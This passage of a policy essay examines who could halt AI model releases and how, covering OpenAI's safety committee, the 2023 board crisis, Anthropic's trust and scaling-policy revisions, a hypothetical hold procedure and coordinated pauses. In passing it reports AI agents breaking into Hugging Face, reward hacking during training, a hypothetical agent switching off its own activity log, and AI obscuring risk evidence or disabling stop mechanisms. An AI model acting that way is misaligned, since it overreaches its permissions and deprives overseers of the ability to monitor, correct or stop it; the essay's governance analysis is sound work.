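In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

OpenAI had models it wanted to release, the committee asked it to wait, and it waited. This is the best evidence that a halting power inside an AI company works. But Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its authority. Without knowing how long the delays lasted, outsiders can't judge what they cost the company. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has only asked for delays that management didn't much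 mind.

Even less is public about July 2026. OpenAI has announced that the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. It has not said whether anyone told the committee that agents were exchanging messages in May, or that responders had let the evaluation continue in June. If nobody told the committee, it could not have intervened, however strong its powers, and if it did know, its members shared the responders' misjudgement.

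In September, TechCrunch reported, in an article republished by InternetUA, that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, including GPT-6 Astra. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of them. The committee presumably allowed Astra's release, six weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. It may have had good reasons but has not published them.

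No public account credits the committee with OpenAI's decision later that month to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported an explanation from the company's head of safety systems. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that the decision had a commercial cost, since the news came on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson credits OpenAI for accepting that cost but considers it reckless to leave such a decision to any private company, since the next one might choose differently.

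In October the three dismissed safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, appealed directly to the committee. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter, was addressed to the committee and two other bodies because they held "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". Forlini reported that the company replied. The committee does not appear to have answered in public, though it may have looked into the matter privately.

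Outside investigators may eventually fill some of these gaps. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general into the break-in. They worry that calling the agents "rogue" will distract investigators from managers' decisions. An obvious question for investigators is what the committee knew and when.

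### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had already used a much larger power once, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned from the company after the board removed him as its chair.

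The dispute was about whether the directors could trust Altman, and they had not tried to halt a release. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. McCauley testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had fostered a "culture of lying" and had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, according to SarkariForms, a site that republishes news. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released that model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. Safety was therefore part of the background, but the board did not order GPT-4 Turbo withdrawn, which OpenAI had announced eleven days before the dismissal.

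The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board. It concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they could not keep him out. Investors had no vote on the board, but they began pressing for his return that weekend. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, announced on Monday that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, one of the directors, changed his mind and signed it too.

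Many employees had a financial reason to sign. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put the deal in doubt. Others feared the company would collapse. A former employee testified in 2026 that she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to prevent that. By the following Wednesday OpenAI had agreed to take him back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board.

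OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not stop the staff from leaving. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, which already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology, they would have gone on building similar models outside the nonprofit's control. The board could then only threaten to let OpenAI collapse. Hardly anyone else at OpenAI was prepared to accept that, though according to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that it could be consistent with the mission.

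A delayed release would be easier to defend than the 2023 board's decision. It probably wouldn't threaten anyone's job, and waiting a month is less trouble than moving to another company. That board also gave staff almost no explanation, whereas a safety committee could show them the test results. OpenAI's employees might even side with the committee. Korbak and colleagues count 394 of them among the signatories of the 2026 petition asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. The events of 2023 are therefore weak evidence that a board can't delay a model for a few weeks, though they are much stronger evidence that it can't impose a decision that most of the staff, the investors and the main supplier all consider ruinous.

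### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in September 2023, two months before the crisis at OpenAI. The Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The plan was for the Trust to choose one director at first and a majority by 2027.

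The trustees can't veto a release. If they learned on a Monday that Anthropic planned to release a dangerous model that Friday, they could try to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could replace the directors they had elected, and the new board could then either instruct the chief executive to wait or appoint a new one. Each step takes time, so the Trust is much better suited to choosing cautious directors years in advance than to stopping a particular model.

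Anthropic also agreed to give the trustees advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company, and they have had a consulting role in changes to its safety policy. Neither the notice nor the consulting role lets them block those actions or changes.

The Trust has one advantage over OpenAI's arrangement, because nobody who stands to profit from a release helps to make its decisions, while most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also serve the company. But a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said it allowed this because the structure was an experiment and might need correcting, and it made the required majority larger as the Trust's power grew. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, objected in 2024 that Anthropic had not published the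 thresholds. Outsiders therefore could not tell how easily stockholders could overrule the Trust.

There is no public record of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust delaying a release or removing a director over safety. Its trustees may have influenced decisions privately, and directors may behave more cautiously because the Trust can replace them. The trustees may also agree with Anthropic's management, as Dessein's model of delegation would predict for monitors a firm has chosen to empower.

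### Promises to pause

A company can also try to bind itself before it knows which model a pause will delay, much as NASA did with its limit on crosswinds. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and has since weakened it twice.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to follow the required safety procedures | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly, and only after consulting governments |
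| 2.0, October 2024 | When a model needed safeguards that Anthropic could not provide | Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world |
| 3.0, February 2026 | When it considered the risk of catastrophe significant | Only if it also believed it was leading the race |

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, only something close to a war would have released the company from its promise to pause. A year later, an ordinary competitor's carelessness could release it, although Anthropic promised to admit the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic need not pause at all if it believes a rival is ahead. The company has revised the policy several times since then.

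Anthropic publicly argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, told Time magazine that stopping unilaterally would not have helped anyone. Version 3.0 replaced the old promise with commitments to publish regular risk reports and a safety roadmap, and to seek outside review. METR's criticisms of those reports show that the change gave the public something of value, but even a candid risk report doesn't halt a model's development or deployment.

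OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clauses about competitors too. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In its looser 2025 framework, DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same year had a similar effect because its test was whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and a model that only matched one already on sale might not.

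These clauses make most sense for misuse, because withholding a model protects few people if a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model. They make much less sense when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's agents, for example, would have done just as much damage at Hugging Face if every other laboratory had been reckless. No developer appears to have publicly invoked such a clause, perhaps because each has been able to meet or rewrite its standards without doing so.

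A company can rewrite a standard shortly before it would apply. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal the model's weights. The change may have been sensible, since a skilled employee with access is very hard to stop. But a reader of the earlier version would have expected Anthropic either to provide the protection or to delay the release.

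OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level depends on safeguards that the company had intended to specify before any model reached that level. Its 2025 framework left them unspecified, and OpenAI had still not revised it when it rated Astra Critical. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was therefore improvising safeguards when it needed them. The promise still had some effect, because OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new security rules. But the company decided which safeguards would be sufficient while the model was waiting for release.

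OpenAI's commitment to stop development at the Critical level has little legal support. Not For Private Gain found that the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California's SB 53, omits the commitment. OpenAI could therefore argue that breaking it would not violate the framework that SB 53 enforces.

OpenAI's Charter contains an older promise: if a careful project with compatible values comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The two states required the company to adopt the Charter's principles, and the promise is still on its website. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. In a 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain considered that necessary to make it legally binding. OpenAI has given little indication of when it would act on the promise.

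### Is a lone pause worse than none?

The argument about rivals deserves serious consideration because it could be true, even if it is convenient for the companies that make it. Whether it is true depends on what their rivals do.

Suppose a careful developer is ahead of a careless rival. If the developer continues, the chance of a catastrophe is 4%. If it pauses and the rival takes the lead, the chance rises to 6%, but if the rival responds by pausing too, the chance falls to 1%. Pausing is safer only if the rival is more than 40% likely to follow. A developer that expects its rival to continue would therefore raise the risk by pausing, but would have to pause anyway if it had promised to do so whatever its rival does.

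The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the rival would be no more dangerous in the lead than the careful developer, a pause can't make matters worse and might make them much better. The careful developer may also keep its lead through a short pause. Continuing may itself speed up the race, since a strong new model gives competitors something to copy and a reason to hurry.

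The developer making the calculation is also a poor judge of which company is more careful. If two companies each put the danger at 4% with themselves in the lead and 6% with the other in the lead, neither will pause, and at least one of them is wrong. The people making these estimates own shares in the company they favour. An outsider with the same information might reach a different figure, which is a reason to let a body like OpenAI's committee decide. But even an unbiased committee with authority over only one company could not stop a rival from continuing, a problem that proposals for a coordinated slowdown try to solve.

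Recent events don't fit the companies' argument neatly. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks, both without any public assurance that competitors would wait. Anthropic's delay came nine months after it gave up its promise to pause alone. It seems companies will sometimes pause alone when the pause is limited and they can choose the moment. They have been much less willing to commit to a pause whose length and timing they can't control.

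### How few real tests there have been

A convincing test of an internal halting power would need a body that wanted to stop a release, managers who wanted to proceed, a large cost to stopping, and enough published information for outsiders to see who prevailed. No case so far has all four. The crisis of 2023 had the conflict and the cost, but it concerned a chief executive rather than a release. The committee's two formal delays may have been real contests, but Kolter reported no resistance and the cost is unknown. With GPT-6.1 Astra the cost was visible, but there is no sign that the leadership wanted to release the model over anyone's objection. Anthropic changed its promise to pause before it ever had to stop for long to keep it.

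There are too few cases to support a confident answer either way. OpenAI twice accepted a delay, which is hard to explain if internal halting powers are a sham, but the public knows almost nothing about either delay. OpenAI's board also lost its only open fight within five days.

A harder test may come with OpenAI's planned stock market flotation, which its chief financial officer told employees to expect in 2027 or sooner. Once the shares trade publicly, the share price will show investors' reaction to a halted release within minutes, and investors may sue. The rule against considering investors' financial interests could then protect directors, who could tell a court that they were not allowed to put the share price first. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's control and the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the flotation.

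## How could a halting power be built to withstand commercial pressure?

If OpenAI went public, the wording of its safety agreements would stay the same, but the people who apply them would have more to lose from a halt. No design can remove that pressure, but designers can decide in advance who faces it and what happens if those people give in or do nothing.

### Who can dismiss or defund the holder?

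A safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss will probably halt releases about as often as the chief executive wants. The usual remedy is to appoint the officer for a fixed term and allow removal only for misconduct, and only by people who have no part in the release decision. A single long term is better than a short renewable one because the officer never has to seek reappointment.

Whoever holds the halting power needs a protected budget. OpenAI's leaders limited the Superalignment team by controlling its access to computing, so a guaranteed salary alone would not be enough. The holder also needs a fixed allocation of computing power and staff, set before anyone knows which model it will test.

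Paying a safety officer in company shares creates a less obvious pressure not to halt a release. If the officer owns $20 million of shares and a halt would lower the price by 1%, halting costs the officer $200,000. Paying in cash would remove that cost, though it might make the job harder to fill at a company where other employees are getting rich from their shares.

These protections do little if the company picks someone compliant at the start. An outside body could make the appointment or choose from a shortlist, but it would have to know the field well enough to recognise a good candidate.

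### Does a release need a signature, or does a stop need an order?

The MONITOR bill requires officials to sign off on a release before it can go ahead, so the release waits if they are unsure or overworked. Under the FRONTIER bill, officials have to issue an order to stop a release, so it goes ahead in the same circumstances. A sign-off rule also makes commercial pressure easier to resist, because the company has to persuade whoever holds the power to sign a document, rather than just to say nothing.

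Pressure can still produce a signature. Morton Thiokol's managers approved the Challenger launch after about half an hour of private discussion. A few details make a sign-off rule harder to bend:

- The approval covers one version of the model, one set of safeguards and one group of users. A material change to any of them cancels it.
- Missing a deadline never counts as approval.
- If the holder is away, a deputy named in advance signs. The executive who wants the release cannot choose a substitute.
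- The signature unlocks something the release needs, such as an access key, which Microsoft did not need for its GPT-4 test in India.

Some schemes would require several signatures. If two signatories each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones, and judge independently, requiring both signatures lets through only 4% of dangerous models but holds up 19% of safe ones. Two people who read the same company report don't judge independently, so the real improvement in safety would be smaller.

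A rule that covers only public release would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) proposed that each company set up a board to oversee internal deployment (a developer's use of its own model) and a team to enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. They also proposed a report on each advanced model before staff start using it. Both bodies would be part of the company, so their members would need the same protection from dismissal as a safety officer.

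Perez describes proposals to build approval into computer chips, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. A model would then need approval for as long as it ran. He notes that the result would depend on who decides whether to renew the authorisation and on what evidence.

### What starts a stop, and how long does it last?

If the trigger for a halt is agreed in advance, whoever holds the halting power does not have to argue that this particular model, with this particular launch date, is the one to hold back. But the trigger has little force if the company decides whether the model has reached it. In his survey of forty instruments, Perez found only two risk-based triggers that did not depend on the regulated company's own judgement: Korea's emergency shutdown and a temporary rule in Vietnam.

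In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025), Newman, Raman and colleagues argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set the thresholds and check whether models are approaching them. They found it "chilling" that Google alone decided where its threshold lay, whether a model had crossed it and how to respond. They also recommend a margin of safety. If 50% success on a set of hacking tasks marks the danger point, and testers might underestimate a model by ten percentage points, the hold should begin at 40%.

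Fixed triggers cover only dangers that someone foresaw. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery when it launched the GPT-4o update, so no numerical limit would have stopped it. A monitor therefore also needs some power to stop a release on judgement, and limiting how long the stop can last makes that power easier to grant. In the example of the release worth 100, a pause that costs 10 and prevents the harm is worthwhile for society once the chance of danger exceeds 0.2%, compared with 2% for cancelling the release. The rule should therefore require stronger evidence for longer stops.

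Companies can also weaken a trigger by rewriting it, as Anthropic did with a security standard about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4. One answer is to let companies change a trigger at any time but apply the weaker version only to models whose training starts after the change.

If whoever holds the halting power had to cover the cost of an unnecessary stop, they would hardly ever stop anything. If the developer covers all of it, it has a reason to produce reassuring evidence quickly, but also a reason to punish whoever raised the alarm. A fund paid for by all developers could refund part of the loss. A full refund would leave the developer in no hurry to settle the doubt.

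### Overrides, restarts and appeals

An override should at least leave a record, as it did when NASA's Administrator overruled two senior officials about a shuttle flight in 2006. An AI company could disclose an override publicly within a day and give the full reasons to a regulator. If the details would help an attacker, it could release a public version of the reasons later.

There should also be a public record of stops. According to Perez, Anthropic rolled back some training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after discovering reward hacking, in which a model earns its score without doing the task as intended. It froze some training environments in April. The company disclosed neither stop until August, so for months outsiders could not have known that it had been willing to interrupt its own work.

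Restart conditions protect both sides. Without them, the developer can't tell what it has to fix, and the holder faces fresh pressure every day to declare the problem solved. Perez would require an emergency order to:

- identify the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to other users;
- state its reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary;
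- specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the developer has met them.

He would also give everyone affected a prompt review. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days. It could also seek review in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, so a company could spend a week offline before getting a first answer. That may be tolerable in a real emergency, but the bill sets no expiry date or restart conditions for an order, which makes a mistaken one more damaging.

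### Seven possible holders

A rule can set triggers, time limits and restart conditions for any holder of the halting power, so the table compares holders on matters that are harder to fix by rule. It assumes that each already has a legal right to halt a release. Ratings marked with an asterisk rest mainly on recorded cases, and the others rest on argument.

| Holder | Secure against the developer | Can stop a release within a day | Weighs harm and benefit to outsiders | Gives reasons and allows appeal | Can also stop rivals |
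|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officer | Weak* | Strong* | Weak | Weak | No |
| Board committee | Medium* | Medium | Medium | Weak* | No |
| Outside evaluator | Medium* | Medium | Medium | Medium* | Where it has access |
| Insurer | Medium | Weak | Medium | Weak | Its own clients |
| Cloud provider | Medium | Strong* | Weak | Weak | Its own customers |
| Regulator | Strong | Medium* | Medium | Medium* | Yes, within its territory |
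| Court | Strong | Weak* | Medium | Strong* | Only parties to a case |

A safety officer's security is rated low because of cases in banking and at OpenAI, although the reasons for the dismissals at HBOS and OpenAI remain disputed. Staff can act fast, as OpenAI's responders did when they took an internal service offline on 5 July 2026. A board committee is rated more secure because OpenAI's committee twice obtained a delay. An outside evaluator is also rated more secure, because METR kept its access to Anthropic after criticising the company's reports.

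The insurer's ratings are entirely theoretical. An insurer can raise its price or refuse cover, but that halts a release only if the law requires insurance. If the firm in the earlier example had to insure against the full harm of 5,000, a fair premium would exceed its gain of 100 whenever the chance of danger was above 2%, which is also society's threshold. Insurers have little past data for pricing an AI catastrophe, and a large enough one would bankrupt them.

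Cloud providers and online platforms have cut off some of the systems in Perez's incident data. But a provider may be reluctant to cut off a large AI developer, which is a valuable customer and which the provider may partly own. Courts routinely give reasons and hear appeals, but they are usually too slow to stop a launch that is days away.

A regulator is the best overall choice to hold a halting power, but the main objection is that a government could misuse the power for political ends. An official whom the president can dismiss is protected from pressure by the developer but not by the White House. Fortune (2026) wrote that the US government had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June, during that period. A statute that set out public triggers for a halt, required written reasons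 and made each halt expire quickly would make a political halt harder to disguise. A determined government could still find another law to use.

No holder is strong in every column, so it makes sense to split the power. People close to the model could start a short halt, and someone more independent could decide whether to extend it.

### A disputed release, hour by hour

The following procedure is hypothetical. A company plans to release an AI agent on Thursday at 10:00. On Wednesday at 10:00, an embedded assessor finds that the agent switched off its own activity log in 6 of 200 test runs, or 3%. The product team thinks the test is faulty.

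| Hours after the alarm | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The assessor files a one-page reason. The release key locks automatically for 72 hours. |
| 1 | The company preserves its records and notifies the regulator. Customers keep the previous model. |
| 6 | The product team answers the evidence in writing. |
| 12 | The safety officer and the assessor may end the hold, but only if both agree. |
| 24 | If they disagree, the file goes to the board committee and to three outside reviewers, drawn by lot from the regulator's list. |
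| 24–72 | The reviewers repeat the test themselves. They may end the hold early if they find no danger. The clock stops whenever the company withholds access they need. |
| 72 | The hold expires unless two of the three reviewers find a serious danger that the company has not ruled out. In that case they extend it by up to 14 days and write restart conditions. |

The board committee can impose a longer delay of its own but cannot shorten the hold. Only the regulator can extend a stop beyond the 14 days, and the company can appeal to a court. If the regulator overrides the reviewers and permits an early release, it has to publish the decision the same day.

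#### If the alarm is true

The reviewers repeat the test and see the agent disable its log in 10 of 300 runs. They extend the hold on Saturday at 10:00. The company finds that the agent had permission to edit the log and revokes that permission. The restart condition is 1,000 new runs without a failure. An agent that still failed in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of passing.

The company meets the condition the following Friday and releases the agent eight days late. If each day of sales is worth $10 million and the company never recovers those sales, the delay costs $80 million. The chief executive could have made every commercial argument for going ahead, but after the first day the assessor had no power to release the model.

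#### If the alarm is false

In this version, the reviewers find that the assessor's own test script told the agent to switch off the log. They end the hold on Friday at 10:00, and the release is one day late, which costs $10 million. The assessor can still call another hold, but not on the same grounds. The company publishes a short account of what happened, which may help the next assessor avoid the same mistake.

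False alarms like this are tolerable when the danger is large. If a one-day hold causes a loss of 1 in the earlier example, it is worthwhile for society whenever it has more than a 1-in-5,000 chance of preventing the harm of 5,000. If the worst outcome were a harm of 50, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 50. An assessor who called a hold over every oddity would do more harm than good, so the rules might limit each assessor to one hold per release unless new evidence appears.

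A hold can also keep a useful model from people who need it, such as hospital staff trying to repair a security flaw before an attacker finds it. The regulator could let named organisations use the model during the hold, under close monitoring, much as the US government let some organisations regain access to Mythos 5 before everyone else.

#### What could go wrong

Nobody has tried the whole procedure at an AI company, and the 72 hours could be too short. The UK's AI Security Institute ran out of time to finish some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. If reviewers also ran out of time, the hold would expire with the doubt unresolved.

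That default is reasonable for a model that the company runs on its own servers and can withdraw. But nobody can recall published weights, so if the developer plans to publish them, the hold should continue until the reviewers reach a decision.

The reviewers also need evidence they can trust. Anthropic's safety framework, which Perez quotes, warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be good at obscuring evidence. Reviewers who let the developer's models run the tests and summarise the results could approve a release based on evidence produced by the system they were meant to check.

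### Why Perez wants several stopping points

Locking a release key works before launch. Once customers are running an agent, the developer may control only some of the six places where Perez thinks someone could interrupt it. Stopping it at one place may not be enough. For example, if someone shuts down the server running the agent's program, another copy can start elsewhere.

Perez therefore wants the law to require every company that controls one of these places to maintain a way to stop the agent there and to use it when ordered. Before an agent goes into service, those companies would agree on an interruption plan that binds them all. In an emergency, the supervising agency could also give orders to cloud companies, model hosts, and operators of the gateways that connect the agent to other services. None of the existing instruments he surveyed covers that infrastructure.

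He illustrates the need for binding duties with Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in 2008. Security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". This lack of authority would be a bigger problem with a profitable AI agent, because some of the companies would lose money by helping.

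Having several stopping points also addresses the objection that a single authority is a single point of failure. If one company refuses or its switch breaks, another can still act. But Perez warns that a single agency responsible for every stopping point would have to keep in contact with each company, put the steps in the right order and check that each had worked. Dividing the job among agencies would make coordination even harder.

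More switches also give attackers more chances to impersonate someone authorized to use them. Perez would authenticate each command and keep the stopping mechanism out of the agent's reach, so that the agent could not disable it or decide whether to obey.

A deployment process can have many points where a stop is possible without giving many people the power to order one. If five bodies could each impose a long halt, and each independently halted 5% of safe systems by mistake, about 23% of safe systems would be wrongly halted. Under the 72-hour procedure, several people could start a short hold but only the reviewers could extend it, so most mistaken halts would be short.

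Some of Perez's other reforms would make warnings from outside the developer harder to ignore. A hospital that used an AI system would get access to the provider's testing records and report serious incidents to the provider and the regulator at the same time. If the hospital produced credible evidence that a stop might be necessary, the regulator would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline, though it could still decide against a stop. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models, contest a developer's findings and get an answer from the regulator.

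Perez also plans for halts that fail or come at a bad time. Physical equipment run by an agent would have a manual control that anyone nearby could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. A regulator would hesitate to switch off a system if patients might die as a result, so this requirement would make halting easier to justify.

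### What if competitors carry on?

Even a perfectly designed power to halt one company leaves its rivals free to continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both cooperated than if neither did.

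Suppose two developers each score 0 if both continue. If both pause, each loses 10 in sales but avoids an expected 25 of harm, for a score of 15. If only one pauses, it loses 40 in sales and avoids an expected 5 of harm, so it scores −35. Its rival gains 30 in sales and avoids the same 5 of harm, so it scores 35. Each developer therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does.

A penalty can change that. A developer that expects its rival to pause will also pause if the expected fine for continuing is more than 20. If an inspector would catch only half of all violations, the fine itself has to exceed 40. A developer that expects its rival to cheat will pause only if the expected fine is above 35. A joint pause therefore needs someone who can monitor each developer and someone who can punish violations.

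In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one count soon after publication, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and Google DeepMind.

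The letter would not give anyone the power to halt a model. Mowshowitz saw this as a strength because people who disagreed about whether to slow down could still agree to prepare the means of doing so. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the letter was "softpedaling".

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since made proposals of their own.

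| Proposal | Who would hold the power to halt | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet; the letter asks for tools |
| Dario Amodei, September 2026 | Each developer, under limits agreed across the industry | Common standards still to be negotiated |
| Dario Amodei, November 2026 | A government agency | Failed tests, or capabilities without matching safeguards |
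| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, November 2026 | Nobody named | Limits on AI's ability relative to people's |

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, who could verify whether a company was keeping its promises but could not stop it. Anthropic committed itself only to this step. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The plan provided the inspectors that a joint pause needs but did not specify who would penalize violations.

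AI companies need government help partly because agreeing with competitors to hold back products may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to restrict supply. An article in Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others at the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The article argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages safety cooperation, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. An order from a regulator would largely avoid that risk, since each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

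An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, ties a joint pause to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Lack of agreement in principle has not been the main obstacle to such a pause. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But the essay proposes the strongest halting power in the table. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, explains that under this proposal the government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined administrative process. A qualified agency could also stop a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, even if no harm was imminent.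 Parekh considers this close to a licence to train.

Amodei also wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). A waiting period is hard to override quietly because it starts without anyone having to raise an alarm. But it ends automatically, and nobody outside Anthropic can extend it. Transluce's assessment at OpenAI took six weeks, so an outside evaluator might still be working when a 14-day wait ended. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make a timely warning more likely.

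Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which Amodei considers a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company can sometimes delay a model without investors punishing it.

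In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. In a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew.

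Parekh points out that OpenAI names no enforcer, waiting period or role for government. *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes's (2026) commentary on the essay, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh for what OpenAI presents as a starting point. But developers who can raise their own limit will be most tempted to do so just as it begins to restrict them. Such an agreement would need an outsider to measure the models and decide when the limit may rise.

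#### Would the rules protect the companies that wrote them?

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, who had argued the government's case against the company in June, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was using regulation to keep out competitors. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, compares such rules to a drug approval process so expensive that generic drug makers could never enter the market.

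The objection has some force whatever Amodei's motives are. An approval that costs $30 million is a minor expense for a company with $30 billion in revenue but could put one with $50 million out of business. The rules would also burden developers who publish their models' weights the most, because a regulator would have to be confident before release that it would never need to withdraw them. That extra caution is justified on safety grounds, but it would also help Anthropic, which sells access to models it keeps on its own servers.

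Congress could reduce the problem by applying the rules only above a high capability threshold, paying for the tests from public funds and barring employees of existing developers from the panels that review releases. Small companies whose models fell below the threshold would need no approval. But a new company that wanted to compete at the frontier would still face delays that its older rivals did not face when they started.

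#### Developers in other countries

An American agency could enforce a joint pause on American companies, but it could not order a Chinese developer to stop. Export controls on chips might slow that developer, and Amodei wants to keep them while seeking an agreement with China on safety. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each government could use it to warn the other about a dangerous system, but neither could make the other switch the system off.
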